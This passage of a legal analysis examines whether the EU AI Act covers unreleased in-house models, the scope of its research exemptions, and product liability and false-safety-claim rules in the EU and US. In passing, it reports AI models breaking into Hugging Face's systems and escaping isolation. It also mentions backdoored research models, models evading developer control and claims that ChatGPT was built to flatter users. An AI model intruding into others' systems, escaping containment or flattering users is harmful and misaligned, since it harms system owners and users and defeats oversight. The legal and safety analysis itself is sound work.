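The opposing case starts from the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which mentions both "placing on the market" and "putting into service" for systems, but only "placing on the market" for models. When legislators use a term for one thing and omit it for another in the same sentence, courts usually assume the difference is intentional. The 2026 amendments strengthen this argument a little, because legislators reopened Article 2 without extending "putting into service" to models.

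The ordinary meaning of "market" also favours developers. A company that lets its own engineers use its software would not normally say it had put the software on the market. Recital 97 gives libraries, programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies as examples of how a provider may place a model on the market, and these are normally ways of getting a model to someone else.

The own-use exception in the *Blue Guide* supports this reading. The AI Act overrides that exception for systems by including own use in its definition of "putting into service". Its articles contain no such provision for models, so the exception seems to apply to them. Pistillo relies on the *Blue Guide* for the meaning of commercial activity, but the guide's treatment of own use makes his broad reading of "placing on the market" harder to defend.

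These are good reasons to reject that broad reading. They are weaker against the integration rule, under which a model "should be considered" to be on the market even though nobody has supplied it separately. To avoid that rule, a developer has to argue that a recital cannot create such a special case or that the exception for internal processes applies.

### How far the internal exception reaches

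The exception comes immediately after the integration rule and applies "in any case". A developer can therefore argue that it overrides the rule, so even if a model inside an in-house system counts as placed on the market, its provider has no duties while the use remains purely internal. A coding agent that only employees use seems a natural example.

The use must not be essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and it must also not affect people's rights. A developer that used its own model to sort its job applicants would fail the second condition, because the sorting affects the applicants' rights even though no customer sees the model.

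The meaning of "essential" is much less clear. On a strict reading, a process is essential only if the company could not provide the product or service without it. AlphaEvolve's efficiency gains would not meet that test, since Google could run its data centres without them, at a higher cost. A looser reading would include any process the company depends on in practice. If a developer's engineers relied on an agent for most of their code and could no longer maintain the company's products without it, the agent would arguably be essential. The same agent could therefore be outside the model rules in its first month of use and inside them a year later, without a release or any other public event.

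The exception also counts against the view that only release matters. If in-house use could never trigger the duties for models, the legislators would have had no reason to exempt some of it. The recital makes more sense if the duties cover some in-house models, and the dispute is then about which ones.

For the most capable models, the next sentence of the recital may make "essential" irrelevant. Under that sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Since it directly follows the exception, the natural reading is that the exception does not cover these models. The European Commission read it this way in its early questions and answers on general-purpose models. It said that a model built into its provider's own system counts as placed on the market unless three conditions are all met: the model is used for purely internal processes that are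 not essential to a third-party product or service, those processes do not affect people's rights, and the model does not pose systemic risk. A model presumed to pose systemic risk because of its training compute fails the third condition unless its provider has rebutted the presumption.

Developers can reply that the sentence refers to "the relevant obligations", most of which the Act links to placing a model on the market. On this reading, "always" removes an exception but does not itself put a model on the market. That seems right, but it helps the developer only if the integration rule does not apply. The rule applies once the developer has built the model into a system and given the system to staff in the Union, and the exception is then no longer available.

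A developer that uses a powerful model in-house would have a better defence if it described the work as research rather than as an internal process, because the research exclusion limits the definition of a general-purpose model. A model outside that definition cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, whatever "always" means. How far this defence would succeed also depends on the separate exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8).

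### The Commission's guidance

The European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 count some in-house use as placing a model on the market. Most of their examples, as Freshfields reports, involve giving outsiders access to the model through a programming interface, a cloud service, a mobile app or a copy installed on a customer's own servers. The last example is a model that the developer runs only in its own internal processes, if those processes are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or affect people's rights in the EU.

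Under the recital, the duties do not apply if the use is non-essential and leaves people's rights unaffected. They can therefore apply if the use is essential or affects those rights, and the Commission's guidelines use that case as their example. Under the guidelines, then, a model can be on the market without leaving the company.

They only partly support Pistillo, though. He cites them as confirming that use for "internal processes" can count as placing a model on the market, but he does not quote the conditions attached. With those conditions, the example does not show that every business use counts.

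The later guidance is also less explicit about systemic risk than the early questions and answers, because its example of internal processes, as Freshfields and the Commission's FAQ present it, does not repeat the third condition. This omission does not by itself withdraw the condition, and the guidelines may be describing only ordinary models, but a developer in a dispute could point to the difference.

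Neither document binds the Court of Justice, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Since August 2026, a developer that relies on the narrow reading has therefore risked a fine if the Court later disagrees.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that it used only internally. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published by the legal website Lawfare in September, Andrš (2026) argues from this case that the Act may cover models that a company never releases, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. The Act's text supports this claim, because a developer can argue that such models fall outside the Act but cannot safely rely on those arguments.

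A month later, also in Lawfare, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argued that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

### Three cases

Suppose an American developer has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, has not rebutted the presumption of systemic risk and has not released the model anywhere. It builds the model into a coding agent for its own engineers. The table shows what the Act would cover on each reading, leaving aside the research exemptions.

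| Case | Only release counts | European Commission's statements | Pistillo's reading of Recital 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in Dublin use the agent | The system | The system and the model | The system and the model |
| Only staff in California use the agent | The system, if someone uses its output in the Union | Possibly the model, if it is essential to a service sold in the Union | The system, if someone uses its output in the Union |
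| The developer has not yet built the model into any system | Nothing | Nothing, unless the model is used in an essential internal process | Nothing |

In Dublin, the agent is an AI system in use in the Union, so the developer has put it into service whatever a court decides about models. The readings differ about the model. If the integration rule applies, the developer owes all the systemic-risk duties, even though the model has no customers. The Commission's entry depends on its early questions and answers, which exclude models with systemic risk from the internal exception. For a model trained with, for example, 5 × 10^24 operations and not designated by the Commission, the result would depend on whether the agent's work was essential to a product or affected people's rights.

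The corporate structure could matter too. If the Dublin engineers work for a separate Irish subsidiary, the American parent has supplied the agent to another legal person. That looks more like an ordinary supply to a deployer than own use, so it is harder to argue that the model never left the developer.

If only staff in California use the agent, the developer has not put it into service "in the Union", so the integration rule does not apply. Article 2(1)(c) might still apply if, for example, engineers in Dublin use code the agent wrote. But that provision covers systems, not models, so it would add few obligations for a coding agent.

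The Commission's example of internal processes is harder to apply here. The words "in the Union" clearly limit whose rights count, but it is uncertain whether they also limit where the process takes place or where the third parties are. A model that runs in California and is essential to a service sold in Germany might be on the Union market. A coding agent has a weaker connection to the market, because customers use the software it helped to write, not the agent itself.

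A developer could therefore avoid much of the uncertainty by keeping unreleased models away from its European staff. This would be somewhat inconvenient and would not make the models any safer. An agent running in California could still break into a server in Paris, and the break-in probably would not count as someone "using" the agent's output in the EU.

The clearest exclusion is for a model that is not yet part of any system. Pistillo accepts that such a model remains outside the Act until the developer releases it or puts into service a system that contains it, although the duty to notify the Commission may arise during training. If a model with systemic risk were "always" covered, even as a file of weights on a server, the research exclusion could never apply to the most capable models, and nothing in the recital suggests that the legislators intended this.

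In practice, a model soon gains components that turn it into a system. The recital gives a user interface as an example of such a component, so a simple chat window for staff might be enough. Testers who connect the model to a command line or a web browser also create something very like a system, often well before anyone uses the model for ordinary work. Whether the Act applies to this testing depends on the exemption in Article 2(8).

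## What counts as exempt research and testing

A developer that uses an unreleased model in-house can also argue that the work falls under one of the AI Act's two exclusions for research and testing. Article 2(6), as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, excludes a system or model, along with its output, if someone "specifically" developed it and put it into service with scientific research and development as its "sole purpose". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. The European Union left both exclusions unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026.

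Article 2(6) exempts a tool for as long as people use it only for science. One of Pistillo's examples is a model that Google DeepMind developed with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. Biologists could use it for years without coming under the Act. Article 2(8) instead exempts an activity, and only temporarily. If a company spends eight months training and testing a chatbot, that work is exempt, but the exemption ends when the chatbot goes into service.

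### Scientific and product-oriented research

According to Recital 25, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act does not apply to scientific or "product-oriented" research before a system or model enters service or reaches the market. After that, the research exemption covers only systems built and used solely for scientific research. Other systems remain subject to the Act even if people use them for research. A drug company that gives its chemists a general-purpose chatbot therefore gets no exemption merely because they use it for science.

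Under Article 2(8), the exemption ends when a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. A company can put a system into service for its own use, so the exemption can end on the day its staff start working with it. The European Commission's FAQ leaves out putting into service and describes the exemption as covering research, development and prototyping before a system or model is "released on the market". A developer could cite this wording to argue that only release ends the exemption, but the argument is weak because the FAQ is a summary of the rule.

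It is also unclear how much of the earlier work Article 2(8) covers. Apollo Research's 2025 summary put planning, the first large training run and later training all outside the Act, but Pistillo writes in his 2026 commentary that the exemption could cover all of these activities or only some. At least one duty, to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, can arise during training. Exempt work must also comply with other EU law, so the exclusion does not excuse unlawful training on personal data.

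The words "specifically" and "sole" keep Article 2(6) narrow. Pistillo takes them to mean that the system or model must be both built and used only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper also read the exception narrowly. Recital 109 is broader because it refers to people who "develop or use" models for scientific research. Under that wording, a general-purpose model could qualify once a scientist used it only for research. Pistillo rejects this reading based on the Court's case law on recitals.

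### A model that helps to build its successor

Suppose a developer has trained model A and built it into an agent for its research staff in the Union. The agent proposes experiments, writes training code and analyses results for model B, which the developer plans to sell. Developers already work in roughly this way. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that the company's model Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month in *Research acceleration* that it had reached this goal.

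The developer could argue that the agent's work is scientific because machine-learning researchers form hypotheses, run controlled experiments and often publish the results. A recital in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supports a broad meaning of "scientific" that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. If the same meaning applied here, a commercial laboratory could qualify. The agent would also meet the "sole purpose" condition if the developer built it only for researchers and nobody else used it. Because Article 2(6) covers output, the developer could pass the agent's results to its product team.

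If the first argument fails, the developer can invoke the research exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model, which does not require the research to be scientific or to concern the same model. A model used only to develop another model therefore seems to fit the exclusion.

On the narrow reading, the agent's work is product development, because the developer intends to sell model B. Pistillo suggests that product-oriented research includes any scientific work that improves AI capabilities, products or training processes. The agent would then be one of the "other" systems that remain subject to the Act under Recital 25, even though researchers use it.

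Pistillo interprets Article 2(8) as covering the work that comes before a system's own deployment, not research that a deployed system carries out, so it gives the developer little help. On this reading, the training run for model B is exempt, but the agent that designed the run is not, because it is already in service. For the same reason, the integration rule in Recital 97 treats model A as placed on the market, which defeats the argument from the definition. The law then treats the agent as an ordinary business tool, much like one that drafts contracts for the legal department.

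The narrow reading fits the text better, but Recital 25 doesn't fully support it. The recital uses "product-oriented" only for work done before a system enters service or reaches the market, and it never defines the "scientific research and development" in Article 2(6) as research without a product in view. Pistillo has to infer that definition from the contrast between the two terms. He also notes that "scientific research and development" might not include research on AI at all, which would narrow the exemption further.

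The other weak point is that Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models. Pistillo leaves open what happens when a developer builds a system purely for science around a general-purpose model. If the system is exempt, it is harder to argue that putting the system into service places the model on the market. Under the integration rule, the duties for models apply "in addition to those for AI systems", which suggests that the system has duties of its own. A court could still hold that the model is covered, but it would have to explain why an exempt system brings its model within the Act.

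The table shows how each reading applies to several arrangements, on the assumption that the staff work in the Union and the general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

| What the developer does | Reading that favours the developer | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trains model B, which nobody yet uses | Exempt under Article 2(8) | Exempt under Article 2(8) |
| Runs a research-only agent on an unreleased general-purpose model | Agent and model exempt | Agent and model covered |
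| Runs the same agent, but also gives staff the model for office work | Agent exempt, model covered | Agent and model covered |
| Runs the same agent on a model already on sale in the Union | Agent exempt, model covered | Agent and model covered |
| Trains a small model to study deception and uses it for nothing else | Exempt under Article 2(6) | Exempt under Article 2(6) |

The readings differ most in the second row, where model A is unreleased and only researchers use it. A developer is unlikely to keep its best model in that position for long, because the model is also useful to its engineers and lawyers, and eventually to paying customers. Once they use it, the developer can no longer argue that research is the model's sole purpose, although it can still argue this for the research agent.

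Organisations outside the AI industry have also found the exemptions unclear. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* records requests for guidance on how Articles 2(6) and 2(8) apply in practice, especially in pre-clinical research and product development.

### The comparison with chemicals law

Pistillo looks for a definition of scientific research in REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which also separates scientific research from product and process research. REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or research "under controlled conditions" using less than one tonne of a substance per year. Product and process research means scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. The European Chemicals Agency's guidance gives the example of scaling up or improving production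 in a pilot plant or a full-scale factory.

Under these definitions, a chemist who makes 200 grams of a new solvent in a laboratory is doing scientific research. If the company later puts 50 tonnes through a pilot plant to improve the yield, it is doing product research, even if the same chemist runs the work. Pistillo draws two criteria from the definitions, the scale of the research and its purpose.

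In clear cases, purpose separates scientific AI work from product-oriented work reasonably well. Researchers sometimes train "model organisms", models given a deliberate flaw to study. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, then tested whether safety training removed it. Others do mechanistic interpretability, working out what computations a network performs. For this research, OpenAI trained models similar to the now outdated GPT-2, forcing most of their weights to zero to make the calculations easier to follow. Pistillo treats both kinds of work as scientific. His examples of product-oriented work include making better use of graphics chips and developing training methods that fix weaknesses in existing systems.

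Purpose is less helpful when research has more than one use. Pistillo gives the example of an AI system that invents and tests a new way for models to learn, which the developer then adopts for its next generation of models. A method for detecting deception, developed as safety research, may likewise end up in a commercial product. A rule based only on purpose would also depend heavily on how the developer described its own project.

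A limit on scale transfers less well to AI. A limit of one tonne is easy to check, and it restricts how much of a substance can reach people or the environment. A model has no comparable quantity. Its developer can run one copy or thousands without changing the weights, and a single copy with network access can reach computers worldwide. Training compute is measurable, but it indicates capability rather than exposure. Some scientific projects are also enormous. Pistillo mentions the Large Hadron Collider and points out that the GDPR's description of scientific research does not mention scale.

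The requirement that research take place under controlled conditions is more useful. Under the chemicals guidance, this means having procedures to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment, such as admitting only qualified staff and collecting waste. Pistillo suggests that the law may regulate scientific research more lightly because an accident under these controls would do less damage. An AI laboratory could meet a similar requirement by isolating its network and limiting what the model can change. Interpretability work on a small model would normally qualify, but research using an agent with internet access and permission to edit live code would not, even if its purpose were scientific.

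Containment is harder to guarantee for a model with tools than for a chemical, because the model can find and exploit a fault in the isolation, as happened in the summer of 2026. A developer would therefore need evidence that its isolation works against the particular model under test.

REACH also has an intermediate category that the AI Act lacks. A company doing product research can delay registering a substance by five years, but it must notify the European Chemicals Agency, which may impose conditions. The agency therefore knows about the work before the company sells the product. Under the AI Act, a research agent is either exempt, with no general duty to tell anyone about it, or subject to the same rules as other systems. REACH does not bind a court interpreting the AI Act, and Pistillo offers it only as a starting point.

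### Tests in real-world conditions

Article 2(8) ends by limiting its exclusion: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion" (text reproduced by AGORA). Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The trial must aim to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

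A company that wants to try a CV-sorting tool has two options before putting it into service. It can run the tool on its own servers with old applications that recruiters have already decided. This affects no applicant, and Article 2(8) exempts it. Or it can use the tool on people who are currently applying for jobs, in which case it has to follow Article 60:

- It must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain approval, which in most countries it may assume if it hears nothing within 30 days.
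- It needs the informed consent of the applicants, who can withdraw at any time.
- It must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions.
- It may test for up to six months, and can extend the trial by up to six more.
- It must report serious incidents and either remedy the problem immediately or suspend the trial.

Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions* also leaves in place any ethical review that EU or national law requires. Under *Recital 141*, the company may transfer test data outside the Union only with appropriate safeguards. If the company meets these conditions, the trial does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, according to the definition at artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that ignores the conditions loses this protection, so an authority could treat its trial as putting the system into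 service.

Article 60 originally covered only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The 2026 amendments extended it to high-risk systems in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. For cars, aircraft and certain other products, a new Article 60a lets member states permit trials under their own frameworks if these include an agreed testing plan. The main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, so for now a company has less to lose if an authority decides its trial put a system into service.

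Laboratory tests can be hard to distinguish from real-world tests. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, published by HealthManagement.org, considers a hospital system in "silent mode", which collects live patient data but shows its results to nobody. The article concludes that this could be a real-world test if the hospital is trying the system for its intended medical purpose, whereas purely technical checks might remain part of development. It also warns that developers could try to avoid the rules by testing abroad or by adding live data to a simulated environment.

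The limit in Article 2(8) fits frontier models poorly. When a developer tests whether a model can break into computers, it usually wants to know how dangerous the model could be, not whether a product works as intended. The test may therefore fall outside the Act's definition of real-world testing, even if the model has a live internet connection. A court would normally apply that definition, though a regulator could argue that the phrase should have its ordinary meaning because the exclusion is meant for laboratory work.

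Even if the regulator won, the developer would have few additional duties. The Article 60 procedure applies only to high-risk systems, and a test of a coding agent or of hacking ability usually does not involve one. Losing the exclusion also does not place the model on the market, so the test alone would not trigger the duties for models with systemic risk. A company therefore needs approval to try a recruitment tool on willing applicants, while a developer may need none under the AI Act to connect a powerful model to the internet for a hacking test.

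If a model escapes from an environment that its developer believed was isolated, the definition leaves unclear whether the exemption depends on what the developer planned or on what the model actually reached. The developer can say that it designed and ran a laboratory test. A regulator can answer that the test was no longer in a simulated environment once the model reached an outside server. Computer-crime, data protection and liability laws can still apply, because even exempt research has to comply with them.

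A developer that wants official supervision could join a regulatory sandbox, a voluntary programme in which it tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. Each member state must have one running by 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office open a sandbox at Union level, including for many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Those systems could include a research agent.

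### China's rules and medicines law

China excludes much more in-house work from its main rules on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, effective 15 August. Article 2 applies the measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public there. The April 2023 draft had no such exclusion.

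Because the exclusion covers "use" as well as research and development, a Chinese company does not have to decide whether an internal agent does science, product development or office work. The agent that helps build model B would be outside the measures in all three cases. This gives companies more certainty than Articles 2(6) and 2(8), but it also means the measures impose no safeguards on a powerful model while only staff use it. A company may still be unsure whether the measures cover services it sells only to other businesses, because they do not define "the public". Other Chinese laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal data, still apply.

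The measures apply only once a company opens its service to the public, but they then also cover how it trained the model beforehand. For example, it must have used lawful sources of data and respected intellectual property.

Medicines law applies well before a drug is sold. In the United States, a company that wants to give an unapproved drug to people must first file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must then wait 30 days, unless the agency clears it sooner, and the agency can put the trial on hold. In the EU, the company needs authorisation, which includes an ethical review, from each country where the trial takes place. Both systems require a report within seven days if a participant has an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening and may be due to the drug.

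Earlier laboratory work needs no such permission, although safety studies must follow good laboratory practice rules. The requirement begins with the first dose given to a person. It applies whether the company calls the trial science or product development, because the participant faces the same risk either way.

Article 60 of the AI Act already requires an approved plan, informed consent and incident reporting, much as a clinical trial procedure does. If the same approach were applied to frontier models, developers could run isolated experiments without permission but would need it before connecting a model to systems that other people own or depend on. A developer would need permission to give the research agent that builds model B access to the internet, but not to run it on a closed network.

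The comparison with drug trials has limits, because trial participants are known and have agreed to take part. A developer may not know in advance which servers a model could attack, and the owners of those servers have not consented. A permit system for AI tests would therefore have to cover how well tests are isolated as well as any planned contact with the outside world. Otherwise it would miss tests that reach other people's systems by accident.

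## Duties that depend on how a model is described and sold

The research exemptions depend on what a developer does with a model before release. Once the developer offers the model to customers, its duties also depend on what it tells them. A sales page can put a system in the AI Act's high-risk class, and a state attorney general may be able to enforce a published promise about testing.

### Intended purpose

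Article 3(12) of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes the specific context and conditions of use in a system's intended purpose, and treats "promotional or sales materials and statements" as evidence of that purpose. A provider's private intentions therefore count for little if its sales staff advertise a different use. The Act has a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

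Intended purpose matters most for systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave providers to classify their own systems, supervised by national market surveillance authorities.

Suppose a developer builds a chat assistant and sells it to companies for drafting letters, summarising reports and writing code. Its instructions, contracts and advertisements state that customers may not use it to assess job applicants. The assistant could rank CVs quite well, but that is not its intended purpose, so it is not high-risk.

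A year later the sales team learns that recruiters like the assistant and publishes a page showing how it picks ten people from 400 applications. The weights and the interface have not changed, but the developer is now selling a tool for screening job applicants. The developer will have to meet all the duties for high-risk systems, including conformity assessment.

Under the draft guidelines, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A provider therefore cannot advertise an assistant for every office task and exclude recruitment only in the terms of service, as many companies would prefer to do. Such an exclusion does not help a provider whose examples or product positioning promote the excluded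 use.

Dessislava Savova, a partner at Clifford Chance, takes a narrower view in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*. She thinks providers of general-purpose systems could argue that failing to prevent a use is different from designing a system for it, unless their own documents refer to the high-risk use. Her argument fits the definition rather well, because advertising a system for every use hardly identifies a "specific context". But it would let a provider avoid the high-risk class by keeping its advertising vague. The guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

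A customer can also change the office assistant's purpose. If an employer adapts it to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes the employer responsible as the provider of a high-risk system. A developer that clearly excludes recruitment wherever it describes the assistant therefore passes the provider's duties to a customer who ignores the exclusion.

Some systems in the Annex III areas are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk, for example if they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. A tool that puts CVs into a common layout might qualify for this exemption, but one that scores applicants probably would not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that leaving the final decision to a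 recruiter does not change the class. High-risk systems must, however, have human oversight.

The table applies the draft guidelines to one model sold in different ways.

| How the developer offers the model | High-risk? | Who owes the main high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant, with recruitment excluded in all materials | No | Nobody |
| The same assistant, which an employer adapts to rank applicants | Yes | The employer |
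| Assistant promoted for every office task, with recruitment excluded only in the terms | Yes | The developer |
| Tool for shortlisting applicants | Yes | The developer |
| Tool that only puts CVs into a common layout | Probably not | Nobody |

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

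### Liability for defective products in the EU

The AI Act's high-risk rules set out what a provider must do before a sale, while product liability law determines who pays if the product then injures someone. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products supplied earlier stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification through a software update counts as a new supply. An assistant that has been on sale for years may therefore come under the new directive when its developer next retrains it heavily.

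Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The recitals confirm that software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or through a cloud service, and they treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

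The same recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, the developer can therefore argue that the answer is information, while the victim's family can argue that the software malfunctioned. Another recital supports the family's case, because it holds manufacturers liable for harm from products designed in a way that lets them develop unexpected behaviour.

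A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider both how the manufacturer presented it and its reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", for instance by children. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer therefore has less control over whether its product is found defective than over the product's risk class. Clear and consistent wording might keep an office assistant out of the high-risk class, but if teenagers foreseeably use it to talk about depression, a court can still ask whether it was safe enough for them. Advertising it as a companion for lonely people would raise the level of safety that users can expect.

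A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once the high-risk duties apply, a developer that wrongly treats its system as low-risk may therefore face that presumption as well as a fine.

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain losses:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
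- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- loss or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally.

Discrimination and pure economic loss do not by themselves create liability under the directive. If a biased tool wrongly rejects a job applicant, she therefore has no claim under it, even though recruitment software is a standard example of a high-risk system. She would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

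### Internal test records as evidence

A person harmed by a chatbot usually has a record of the conversation but knows nothing about how the developer tested the model. Article 9 of the directive therefore requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds if the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.

Suppose a user develops a recognised psychological illness after months of conversations with an assistant and sues, and her chat logs make the claim plausible. The court could order the developer to hand over its tests of how the model answered people in distress, its testers' warnings and the record of its decision to release the model. It could also make the developer compile scattered results into a new document, or present them in a form a judge can follow.

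A disclosure order must be necessary and proportionate, so the claimant cannot search the developer's files at random. The court can protect trade secrets by redacting documents or limiting who attends a hearing. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

These records can date from when the work was exempt from the AI Act. Article 2(8) relieves a developer of the Act's duties during testing, but does not make the results confidential in a later lawsuit. The claim must still concern a defective product that the developer has put on the market or into service. Tests on an unreleased related model would be relevant only if they helped to explain the fault, for instance because both models were trained on the same data.

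This gives developers some incentive to avoid testing that could produce damaging records, but the law also weakens that incentive. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer whose own staff found the fault before release can hardly use that defence, but a developer that ran no tests cannot rely on its own ignorance either, because the test is the objective state of knowledge. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A recital gives AI as an example and adds that the claimant need not explain the system's specific characteristics. A developer with few test records would find that presumption hard to rebut.

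### AI applications as products in US courts

The United States has no equivalent directive. Product liability is a matter of state law, and courts have traditionally applied it to goods rather than services or ideas. Developers therefore argue that a chatbot is not a product.

On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected that argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The mother of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the developer of Character A.I., an app in which users talk to invented characters. The court held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the court's reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged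 design defects".

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. That is hard to reconcile with the court's words, but the judge was only deciding whether the case could continue. The parties settled before any court ruled on the merits, and the decision does not bind other courts.

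The case also involved Google, because the complaint alleged that the company had helped integrate its models into the app. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that, given the court's discussion, any developer that supplies a model for someone else's product might face a claim over an app it did not design, much as a brake manufacturer might after a car crash.

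A larger group of cases concerns ChatGPT. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court ordered twelve lawsuits against OpenAI to be coordinated. The motion for coordination described eight of them, including five with wrongful death claims over people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. The second allegation makes the company's internal safety work part of the case. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", a description that would be decisive if the court accepted it, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

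The coordination order did not address the merits, and neither did a federal ruling of 13 April 2026 in another ChatGPT suit. That suit was brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and then himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that the judge let the case continue alongside a state suit over the mother's death because the two raised different questions.

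Plaintiffs have had more success against social media companies. On 9 June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor, because there was substantial evidence that design features had caused the harm regardless of the content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) expects plaintiffs in AI cases to use the same distinction between design and content, but warns that courts may treat language models differently. The distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot because its developer trained the model that writes the harmful sentence, whereas a social media company can separate its recommendation feed from what users post.

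In October 2026, OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. It asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University on that ground, and also argued that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

### False claims about safety

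A company can also be liable for what it says about a product, even if the product has injured nobody. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

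The FTC has long applied this test to claims about what happens inside a company. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. Customers could not see where Zoom kept its keys, but the FTC could compare the company's practice with its description. Zoom settled and agreed to set up a security programme. An AI developer that tells customers that outside experts test every model before release risks a similar complaint if that is untrue. A claim that it builds AI "with care" is probably too vague to enforce.

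Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but many state laws allow private suits. In the Character.AI case, the court also let a claim under Florida's deceptive practices law go ahead, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports.

California's SB 53 has a more specific rule that applies even when no consumer or sale is involved. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, the law bans every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

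SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evading its developer's or user's control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for depressed teenagers falls outside SB 53, though the FTC could still act.

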